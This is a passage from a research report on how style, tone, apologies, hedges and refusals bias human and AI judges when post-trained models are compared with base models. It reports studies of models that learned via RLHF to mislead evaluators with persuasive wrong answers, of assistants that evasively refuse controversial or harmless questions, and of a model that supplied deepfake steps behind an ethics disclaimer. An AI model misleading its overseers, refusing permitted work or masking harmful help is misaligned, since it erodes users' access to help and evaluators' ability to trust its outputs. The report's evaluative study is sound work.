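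LMSYS also acknowledge that their data are observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and more often correct, and the regression would then attribute some of the value of the reasoning to length. LMSYS said they hoped to run randomised trials to address this.

*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, by LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), covers votes from April to July 2025 and found that the coefficients changed little over time. Scale AI, a data company with a rival leaderboard, also found strong user preferences for length and formatting. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for both, and for how long an answer takes to load.

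### Tone and emojis

The original style control did not account for tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the classes and was told to consider only how the chatbot expressed itself, not whether the topic was cheerful.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to roast them.

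These win rates don't account for which model wrote the answer, so they could partly reflect stronger models writing in a more cheerful tone. The regression holds model strength fixed, and a positive tone still had a strong positive effect, even when formatting features were left out. But a model may write more cheerfully on the prompts it handles well, which could explain some of that effect.

With the extra controls, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this Llama version was customised to optimise for human preference. A developer can evidently train a model to appeal to voters, and such training seems to change the model's tone, among other things.

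The Arena results on tone don't quite match the rewriting experiment, where humans were indifferent to sycophancy, but the two studies measured different things. A cheerful answer full of emojis can still disagree with a user who says modern art is lazy.

### Where base models come in

None of these studies included a base model, so the following is an inference. Pretraining data contains lists and headings, but a base model produces them only where they fit the document it is continuing. Pretraining also doesn't make "Happy to help!" the usual way to begin an answer.

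Post-training introduces these habits, and preference data can reinforce them. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind their reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had picked it 54.4% of the time. Preference optimisation on data like this would push a model towards lists, whether annotators liked the lists themselves or the lists merely came with better answers.

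For comparisons with a base model, style control has one advantage over AlpacaEval's length control. It estimates one set of coefficients from all the models together, so a base model that never writes a heading could still get a correction based on how headings affect votes on other models. Length control estimates a separate length coefficient for every model, so it works poorly when a model's answers are always short.

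In an invented example, a base model writes 40 tokens of plain text and an assistant writes 400 tokens with lists, headings and bold type. The length ratio is −0.82 and the three markdown ratios are −1. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the length ratio and 0.6 for each markdown ratio, the LMSYS coefficients lower the base model's log-odds of winning by about 0.68 for length and 0.12 for markdown. If the two models were equally strong, the assistant would still win 69% of the time, compared with 53% if the answers were the same length.

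The markdown part of this estimate is probably too low. The coefficients come from votes between assistants, where one answer usually had somewhat more formatting than the other, and they may not hold for an answer with none at all. They also describe human voters, and in the earlier tests by Soumik, some judges strongly preferred markdown to the same text in plain prose. An evaluator who uses a judge would therefore have to estimate the coefficients again from that judge's own verdicts. This would take little new software, because LMArena published the code behind its rankings in December 2025, including the extension for style control, but it would require enough prompts on which the compared models vary in style.

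The correction also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count, such as headings or emoji. A base model's answer may lack a direct opening sentence, a consistent voice or a sensible order of points. Because these are not counted, their effect would stay in β and look like a difference in model strength.

### Is formatting part of the quality?

As with length, controlling for formatting can remove something that readers value, such as the numbered steps in a recipe. The rewriting experiment gives this objection some support. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on new examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. This weakened the models' preference for length, jargon and vagueness, and brought their preferences closer to people's. On structure, the models already agreed with people, so the training had no bias to correct.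 Their disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although a rise this small could be due to chance.

Arena now says that rewarding style is not wrong, because good communication matters in a chat. Its greater concern is that a stylish answer can hide errors.

The plain score still suits someone choosing a model for customers, while a style-controlled score suits someone asking whether post-training improved the content. But style control can remove too much. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate, so controlling for length can hide some of the gain in accuracy. Style control can also remove too little, because it doesn't adjust for style features that nobody measured. The style-controlled gap between a base model and its post-trained version could therefore overstate or understate the gain in content.

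As of 2026, Arena lets readers choose between rankings with and without style control. The historical data it released in April contain both versions for text, vision, search and documents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to the uncontrolled version by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This is another reason not to apply coefficients from one setting to another. Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category soon, but the changelog has no entry about it between July 2025 and late October 2026.

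In July 2026 Arena added an optional correction for factual errors. Search agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers, and the answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins that comparison. These results count for 25% of the combined score, and users' votes make up the rest. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this correction and style control address the same worry, that people will choose a well-presented answer full of mistakes. Across the ranked models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factual accuracy and human preference, and most of the top models by preference lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Feuer and colleagues had already questioned whether LLM judges' preferences carry over to more concrete measures.

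A factual check like this is useful for comparisons with a base model because headings and emojis don't raise the score. It would also miss some real improvements. The score is an average over claims, so a base model that correctly answered "six minutes" and stopped would roughly tie with an assistant that explained soft yolks, hard yolks and altitude without a mistake.

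## Do human raters prefer confident, fluent answers to correct ones?

Arena added its factual check because users can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is true. Studies that compare judges with people have the same problem. Mikhailov and colleagues call a judge biased towards length if it picks long answers more often than people do. That comparison shows how well a judge predicts what people like, but if people like confident mistakes, a judge could always agree with them and still be wrong about which model knows more.

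### An authoritative tone hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined how errors in a text relate to its overall quality score. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four post-trained models. One group of paid online raters checked the texts for ten kinds of error, including false claims, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusals lowered the score the most. False claims lowered it much less, as did statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt.

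The raters may care more about truth than the regression suggests. They agreed with each other least when marking false claims, and noise in those marks shrinks the coefficient for false claims.

Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written to a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no less true, and the instructions asked raters to judge truth regardless of the request. The raters still marked them as less factual. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it affect their ratings of specific qualities. If raters treat base models the same way, an answer about boiling eggs that drifts to potatoes would lose marks for accuracy even if every boiling time in it were right.

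In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either in a cautious, uncertain way or authoritatively and persuasively, and hid this instruction from the raters. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | False claims according to raters | False claims according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
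| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' ranking of the answer types by errors was the exact reverse of the actual one. The cautious answers had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the raters reported the most errors in them. For authoritative answers, the raters' error figure was less than a tenth of the researchers'.

The researchers knew their own hypothesis, and the 300 answers were spread over five instructions, two of which varied the difficulty of the language. That leaves about 60 answers per instruction. The difference between cautious and authoritative answers is probably real, but the difference between ordinary and authoritative ones could be chance. Difficult language didn't have the same effect, as raters reported about as many false claims in complex answers as in simple ones.

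Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of causation is unclear, since better answers might also seem more assertive. They found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models differ in many other ways, and a proper test would compare models trained from the same base model.

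Extra explanation can have a similar effect to an assertive tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept a model's answer fixed and varied the explanation. In this part of the study, 179 people each saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Each participant saw a mix of explanations. Some were only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others were short (medians of 24 to 34 words across the three models) or long (medians of 64 to 115 words).

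People trusted an answer more when the explanation was longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78% on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the text didn't convey.

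When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became more accurate, so readers can evidently make use of an answer's tone when it reflects how confident the model is.

Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overrode it, they were right only 33% of the time. The experiment measured trust rather than preference, so it doesn't show the effect on win rates. But raters who can't check the two answers they are comparing have little besides tone and detail to base their choice on.

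### Approval can rise without accuracy

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open base models on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the results with ChatGPT's own answers to 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were surprised by this themselves, and went on to test the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers:

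| Model | Base model | Trained on varied ChatGPT conversations | Trained on short factual questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on this test. Although training on varied conversations produced the answers that raters liked, it made both models do worse on the test than their base models. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a tidy list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

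The test probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge. It gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, so a model that has learned to chat can lose the point by giving the right name in a full sentence. The same rule helps the model in the last column, because its training data had short answers like those in the test. And Zheng and colleagues found that Vicuna, which they trained on more conversations of this type, improved on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

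The raters were somewhat sensitive to ability. They gave better ratings to imitation models built on larger base models, while additional imitation data soon stopped improving ratings. They did not compare an imitation model with its own base model, which often failed to follow the instruction at all. Gudibande and colleagues show that raters can judge a model to be nearly as good as ChatGPT even when it is much less factually accurate. GPT-4 as a judge showed the same trends as the crowd workers, so checking whether the two agreed would not have revealed the problem.

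Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and accuracy on the same answers. They compared supervised fine-tuned models before and after RLHF, so their results apply to the last stage of post-training, not to raw base models.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators were given a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question about it, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had only three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Each task used 250 questions. Approval is the share of outputs that the evaluators considered correct.

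| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

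Accuracy improved little, if at all, in the three cases. For the first row, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

Reduced effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. They used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Before RLHF, the fine-tuned reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence sounded relevant. The programs also became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

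However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

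With the full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues then cut the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model learned so little, but not all of the original result. They had the computing budget to correct only one of the three experiments. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't repeat the training.

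The critique doesn't undermine the finding that evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to persuade. But it removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Wen and colleagues' own control experiment also weakens that claim, since a model trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the wrong answers that remain after well-run RLHF may still be harder to spot than a fine-tuned model's.

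### A poetry contest with a base model

None of these experiments had people rate a raw base model. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, did so in a small contest between the 70B version of Llama 3.1 and two post-trained versions of it, Meta's Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), which makes 60 poems in all. Raters on the platform Prolific compared pairs of poems on the same topic. Some judged which was more original, others which was more pleasant, and others which they preferred. There were 60 comparisons for each topic and question, or 720 in total, and West and Potts used a Bradley–Terry model to find the winning poem in each of the 12 contests:

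| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would have about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality comparisons. Its winning coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the dawn.

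The base model's one win out of four for preference is about what an average model would get, but its typical poem did worse, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 is the middle. Across all the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The raters could recognise originality, but their preferences were almost unrelated to it.

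These correlations are rough because each poem was in only about eight comparisons per contest. The contest is also little evidence of how often a base model writes a usable poem, since West and Potts kept generating until they had enough poems of exactly four lines. That selection makes the contest more useful for the present question, because it removes one of the base model's most obvious handicaps, its failure to follow the requested form, and the base model still lost on pleasantness every time.

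A poem has no correct answer, so the raters can't be called wrong. But an evaluator who collected only preferences would conclude that post-training had improved the poetry, and would miss that the most original poems came from the base model. The same preference may also shape the models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that post-trained models write less varied text than their base models, and cites research that attributes this partly to human preference data, which favours familiar text.

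People also tend to like smoother prose in more factual writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. They tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though many pairs produced no clear preference. The raters were divided on trustworthiness, and some clearly favoured the human originals.

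### Can better conditions fix this?

Careful experts might do better than these raters, who may have been rushed or unqualified, but expertise isn't always enough. Hosking and colleagues found several times as many false claims as their crowd workers did, and they recommend trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. Gudibande and colleagues recommend domain experts and harder prompts. They had removed coding prompts from their own study because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. However, the students in the programming task knew Python, could run the code and earned more for correct verdicts, and they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF.

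More time should help with the reading task. Its answer key came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so people can answer the questions. Few people can read 5,000 tokens closely and check an argument against them in three minutes. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so their study can't show how much an extra ten minutes would improve accuracy.

Access to sources helps only if raters use it. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a list of error types.

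Raters seem to favour correct answers more often when they can already see the relevant source. In a small test for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw the background information along with two conversations and their final answers. They expressed a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%) they chose the answer that a judge had scored as more correct. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 59% to 82%. The test shows that informed raters can often favour the more correct answer, but it doesn't show how much the information contributed, because no group worked without it.

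Another common suggestion is to ask raters narrower questions, but the evidence for this is mixed. An authoritative tone still swayed raters who were asked "Is anything in this answer false?" instead of "How good is it?", as the table of false claims above shows. Wen and colleagues asked only whether an output was correct, and their raters' error rates were also high. But the question did affect what raters paid attention to. When Hosking and colleagues had people check for specific errors before giving an overall score, those people's scores reflected the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. An error checklist can therefore make overall scores depend more on substance, if raters can find the errors.

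### What hiding the model's name can't hide

In a blinded evaluation, raters don't know which model wrote which answer, so they can't favour a famous name. Gudibande et al. and Wen et al. both blinded their raters. Chatbot Arena also discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. Anonymous models on the site can reveal who they are when asked, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used their replies to identify 64 private models from 10 providers.

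A model's writing can reveal which model it is, even when it isn't named. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identified which model had written a text with very high accuracy. For post-trained models, the first few tokens were enough to beat chance. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also finds that models are fairly easy to identify, and reports that each has its own vocabulary and style.

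A rater comparing a base model with an assistant has an easier task than these classifiers, because the rater only has to tell two kinds of model apart. Gudibande and colleagues measured how much the styles differ. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 described the tone as authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's. After a few examples, a rater could probably guess which answers came from the assistant, even without knowing the term "base model".

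This is an inference, since a classifier may detect patterns that people overlook. In the study of scientific writing, most of the participants interviewed had a hunch about which version involved a language model, but their strategies weren't very accurate. But those texts were edited versions of the same original. It would be much easier to tell an answer that opens with "Happy to help!" from one that turns into a forum thread.

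Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent an assistant's style from biasing raters. A rater who recognizes the style could favor the answer because they expect assistants to be more competent. The style can also win votes from raters who don't recognize it, since those who overlooked errors in authoritative answers didn't need to guess which model had written them.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that people may perceive a faster reply as more fluent or reliable. An evaluator can hide the difference in speed by showing both finished answers at once. Differences in style are harder to remove, because rewriting an answer can also change its content, as it sometimes did for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

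## Do hedges, disclaimers and refusals count as harmlessness?

Post-training also teaches a model to apologise, add warnings and decline requests. Some of this makes the model safer, and some of it only makes the model sound safer. A safety score can merge four kinds of behaviour that deserve different treatment:

| What the answer does | Example | Does it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a harmful request | Won't explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi | Yes |
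| Declines a harmless request | Won't explain how to change your own wifi password | No, and it fails the user |
| Adds a warning to unchanged content | "Hacking is wrong", followed by working instructions | Hardly |
| Expresses real uncertainty | "I'm not sure this dose is right for a child" | It can, if the reader then checks |

A model can use the same words for a stock warning and for real uncertainty. "I'm not sure" is informative only if the model is wrong more often when it writes the phrase than when it doesn't.

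### An apology in front of the same text

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether wording alone can change a safety verdict. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. They added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer and changed nothing else. In their example, the apology precedes a list of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

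Eleven judges took two tests. In the first, the judge compared an answer with its apologetic copy and could call a tie, which was the right verdict. The second test compared answers from two different models, before and after the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Same answer with and without apology: wins minus losses for the apology | Two models: change in win rate from the apology |
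|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

As with the rewritten lists, the first test measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. The second is closer to a real evaluation. A rise of 15 points from 50% is about 0.6 in log-odds, which is more than the whole content advantage in the invented example at the start of this report. The rise may understate the effect on answers that comply, because some of the answers must already have been refusals, and adding another apology to a refusal changes little.

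Besides apologies, which most judges rewarded, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested other wording that often accompanies safe answers. Citing a made-up source usually lowered an answer's chances of winning. Ending with an offer of further help or making the same text wordier changed win rates by two points at most.

Checking judges against human labels may not expose this bias. If most of the safe answers in a labelled dataset begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies. In three of the five model families in this study, the larger model agreed with human annotators more often than the smaller one, but it wasn't consistently harder to fool.

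A panel of three judges with different biases did better than single judges, but an apology still swayed it. This is probably because the panel decided by majority vote and two of its members, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, favoured apologies.

All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current judges, though one more recent case shows the same kind of mistake. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a prompt in Telugu about running a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge rated the answer acceptable because it discussed ethics.

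When a judge compares an assistant with a base model, the apology should matter most if both models provide the same risky information and only the assistant adds a warning. This is an inference, because these tests included no base model. If the assistant declines and the base model writes out the instructions, the assistant should win on safety anyway, so the judge's bias changes the result little.

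### Users dislike refusals more than judges do

Judges may also value real refusals more than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, studied 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A classifier with 88% accuracy sorted the answers by type. Ethical refusals cite safety, law or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation such as having no access to live data. Disclaimers mention a concern but still attempt the task. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs as the users, using the general prompt format from Zheng and colleagues.

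Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons judged by users, 31% of those judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama 3 70B. These win rates exaggerate the gap between users and the model judges because users called far more ties. Refusals lost about as often with users (51%) as with GPT-4o (50%). Counting each tie as half a win leaves a smaller gap, with refusals scoring about 29% with users and 41% with GPT-4o.

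Pasch also ran regressions that hold fixed the length of the answer, its similarity to the prompt, and the same features of the opposing answer, including whether it refused. Combining the coefficients for wins and losses, again with a tie as half a win, gives the cost of a refusal in percentage points:

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −30 | −9 | −20 |
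| Technical refusal | −18 | −19 | −27 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more. The judges weren't lenient towards refusals in general, since GPT-4o treated technical refusals much as users did and Llama was harsher. Pasch suggests that safety training led the judges to rate ethical refusals as good behaviour, but the study can't test that explanation. If it's right, it applies to a large share of refusals, because most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026).

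The users aren't necessarily correct here, since someone who asks for help with something illegal has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal. In a companion paper, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch found that users were more forgiving of refusals when the request was highly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. The comparison between judges and users doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can't show how much of the judges' leniency was justified.

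Votes also don't show what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared near-identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and measured whether users sent another message. In seven of the 13 sufficiently precise estimates, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

One of those six was for a base model, LLaMA-13B, with an estimate of +0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +1.8). Kireyev considers this consistent with the idea that users mainly react against refusals from safety-trained chat models. But a refusal from a base model might be just another odd continuation, and the model's ordinary answers may have given people little reason to stay. One base model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

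### Expressed uncertainty often costs points

The picture changes when a judge scores correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER, which adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing the facts. In one part, judges received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to decide whether the model was right. This table shows how often they accepted answers from GPT-4 that humans had marked as correct, in percent:

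| Judge | No phrase added | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

GPT-4o rejected about a fifth more of the correct answers when they sounded unsure, even though it was given the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and did not penalize unsure wording in this test. When the judges instead chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, all five, including GPT-4 Turbo, were less accurate if only the correct one sounded unsure.

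The added phrases barely affected people who checked a sample of 100 answers against the reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% with confident phrases or no added phrase, and 87.0% with uncertain ones. A large bias against uncertain answers would have lowered accuracy, because about 85% of the benchmark's answers were correct, but a small one could have gone unnoticed if people rejected more right and wrong answers alike. Hosking and colleagues had found that raters without an answer key reported the most false claims in cautious answers. A reference answer seems to protect people from this bias better than it protects judges.

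The penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added phrases expressing uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8% of the time, a drop of about 1.6 in log-odds. Some of this penalty may be fair, because an assistant that says it isn't completely certain how many milliseconds there are in five seconds is less useful than one that just says 5,000. The penalty is most clearly unfair when the judge only has to decide whether an answer is correct.

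Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in the material used for preference optimisation. They gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by a reply that stopped before naming a city, so the scores reflect the opening phrases and not complete answers. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The bias was much smaller in the human preference data used to train that reward model, where uncertain phrases appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones.

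Zhou and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2. When prompts encouraged the models to express their confidence, the base models used more uncertain phrases than confident ones. The models trained with RLHF generally did the reverse, although the smallest Llama 2 chat model still used more uncertain phrases. A judge that penalises uncertainty would therefore tend to favour the post-trained version even if both gave the same facts. The effect is probably small for ordinary questions, because without such encouragement only about 5% of the answers from the chat models they tested contained any expression of confidence.

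Expressions of uncertainty can be useful. When chat models answered multiple-choice questions, their answers were right 53% of the time with a confident phrase and 32% of the time with an uncertain one, compared with 25% for guessing. The confident phrases greatly overstated the models' accuracy, but a reader who double-checked the uncertain answers would have caught more errors than one who checked at random. In a separate experiment, 25 participants relied on answers with confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with plain openings equally often. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers with uncertain openings. Training a model to drop "I'm not sure" can therefore make people trust it more without making it more accurate.

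Users may not reward honesty about limits either. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91.

### The rubric decides the sign

The same cautious phrase can raise a response's score in one evaluation and lower it in another because the evaluations use different criteria. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a harmlessness judging prompt whose criteria include whether a response gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". Under this rubric, medical advice that begins with "I'm not certain, but" has a legitimate advantage over the same advice without the phrase. Under EMBER's rubric, the phrase should make no difference, but in practice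 it often lowers the score.

Disclaimers seem to have little effect when the question is which answer is better. In Pasch's data, answers with ethical disclaimers won about as often as ordinary answers, both with users and with the two judges. After adjusting for length and the other features, disclaimers reduced the win rate by 5 to 11 points. By contrast, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a large bonus for apologies when they asked which answer was safer.

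The judge's reward for cautious wording, c in the log-odds formula, therefore depends on the rubric as well as the judge. It can be positive for safety and negative for correctness. If an evaluator averages the two scores, the biases may partly cancel in the average, but both scores will still be wrong.

A rubric that specifies how to treat warnings can prevent some of this. *SafeArena* (2025), a safety benchmark for agents that carry out tasks on websites, instructs its judge not to count a response as a refusal if it mentions moral or legal considerations but still provides help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking judges whether a text contains a particular kind of harm, such as misinformation, instead of which text is safer.

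Rubrics can't remove every mistake, because a judge also has to understand the request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of needless refusals, found that the word "illegal" could lead judges to label a question as toxic when it was about which methods of stock trading are illegal. A judge that makes this mistake may then credit a model for refusing a reasonable question.

### How raters came to reward evasiveness

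Anthropic's early work on RLHF already showed a tension between safe and useful answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, so the rule they had learned was often backwards there. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for instance, the more cooperative answer is usually the more harmful one.

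Reward models trained on both datasets did well on both, but the harmlessness data was also weak because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses. This taught the model more about what to avoid than about how to answer a harmful request well.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. They point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

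Their new method aimed to produce an assistant that explains its objections. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a short list of written principles, and they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and these comparisons replaced the human labels for harmlessness.

They also changed the evaluation by telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Bai and colleagues say this instruction narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

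All of these models were post-trained, but how raters score evasive answers should also affect how much safer a post-trained model looks than a base model. The new instruction has its own bias, since it lets some helpfulness into a score meant to measure harmlessness. Bai and colleagues partly avoid this problem by plotting harmlessness against helpfulness. Their new models were less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, which a single combined score would not have shown.

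### Scoring safety and usefulness together

Some recent benchmarks record refusals separately instead of treating them as safe or unsafe. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tests answers about mental health, tells its judge that a refusal is not in itself an ethical violation. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had experts check 4,496 answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and labelled refusals and evasions "not applicable".

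How an evaluator counts refusals can change a model's alignment rate a lot. Fanar, a Qatari model, gave 565 aligned answers to 1,124 questions and had 140 marked as not applicable. Many of its responses contained only a notice that the provider had filtered them. Its alignment rate is 50% if refusals count against it, 57% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 63% if they count as aligned. Other models' rates barely change, because ChatGPT received the "not applicable" label once and Gemini and Grok never did.

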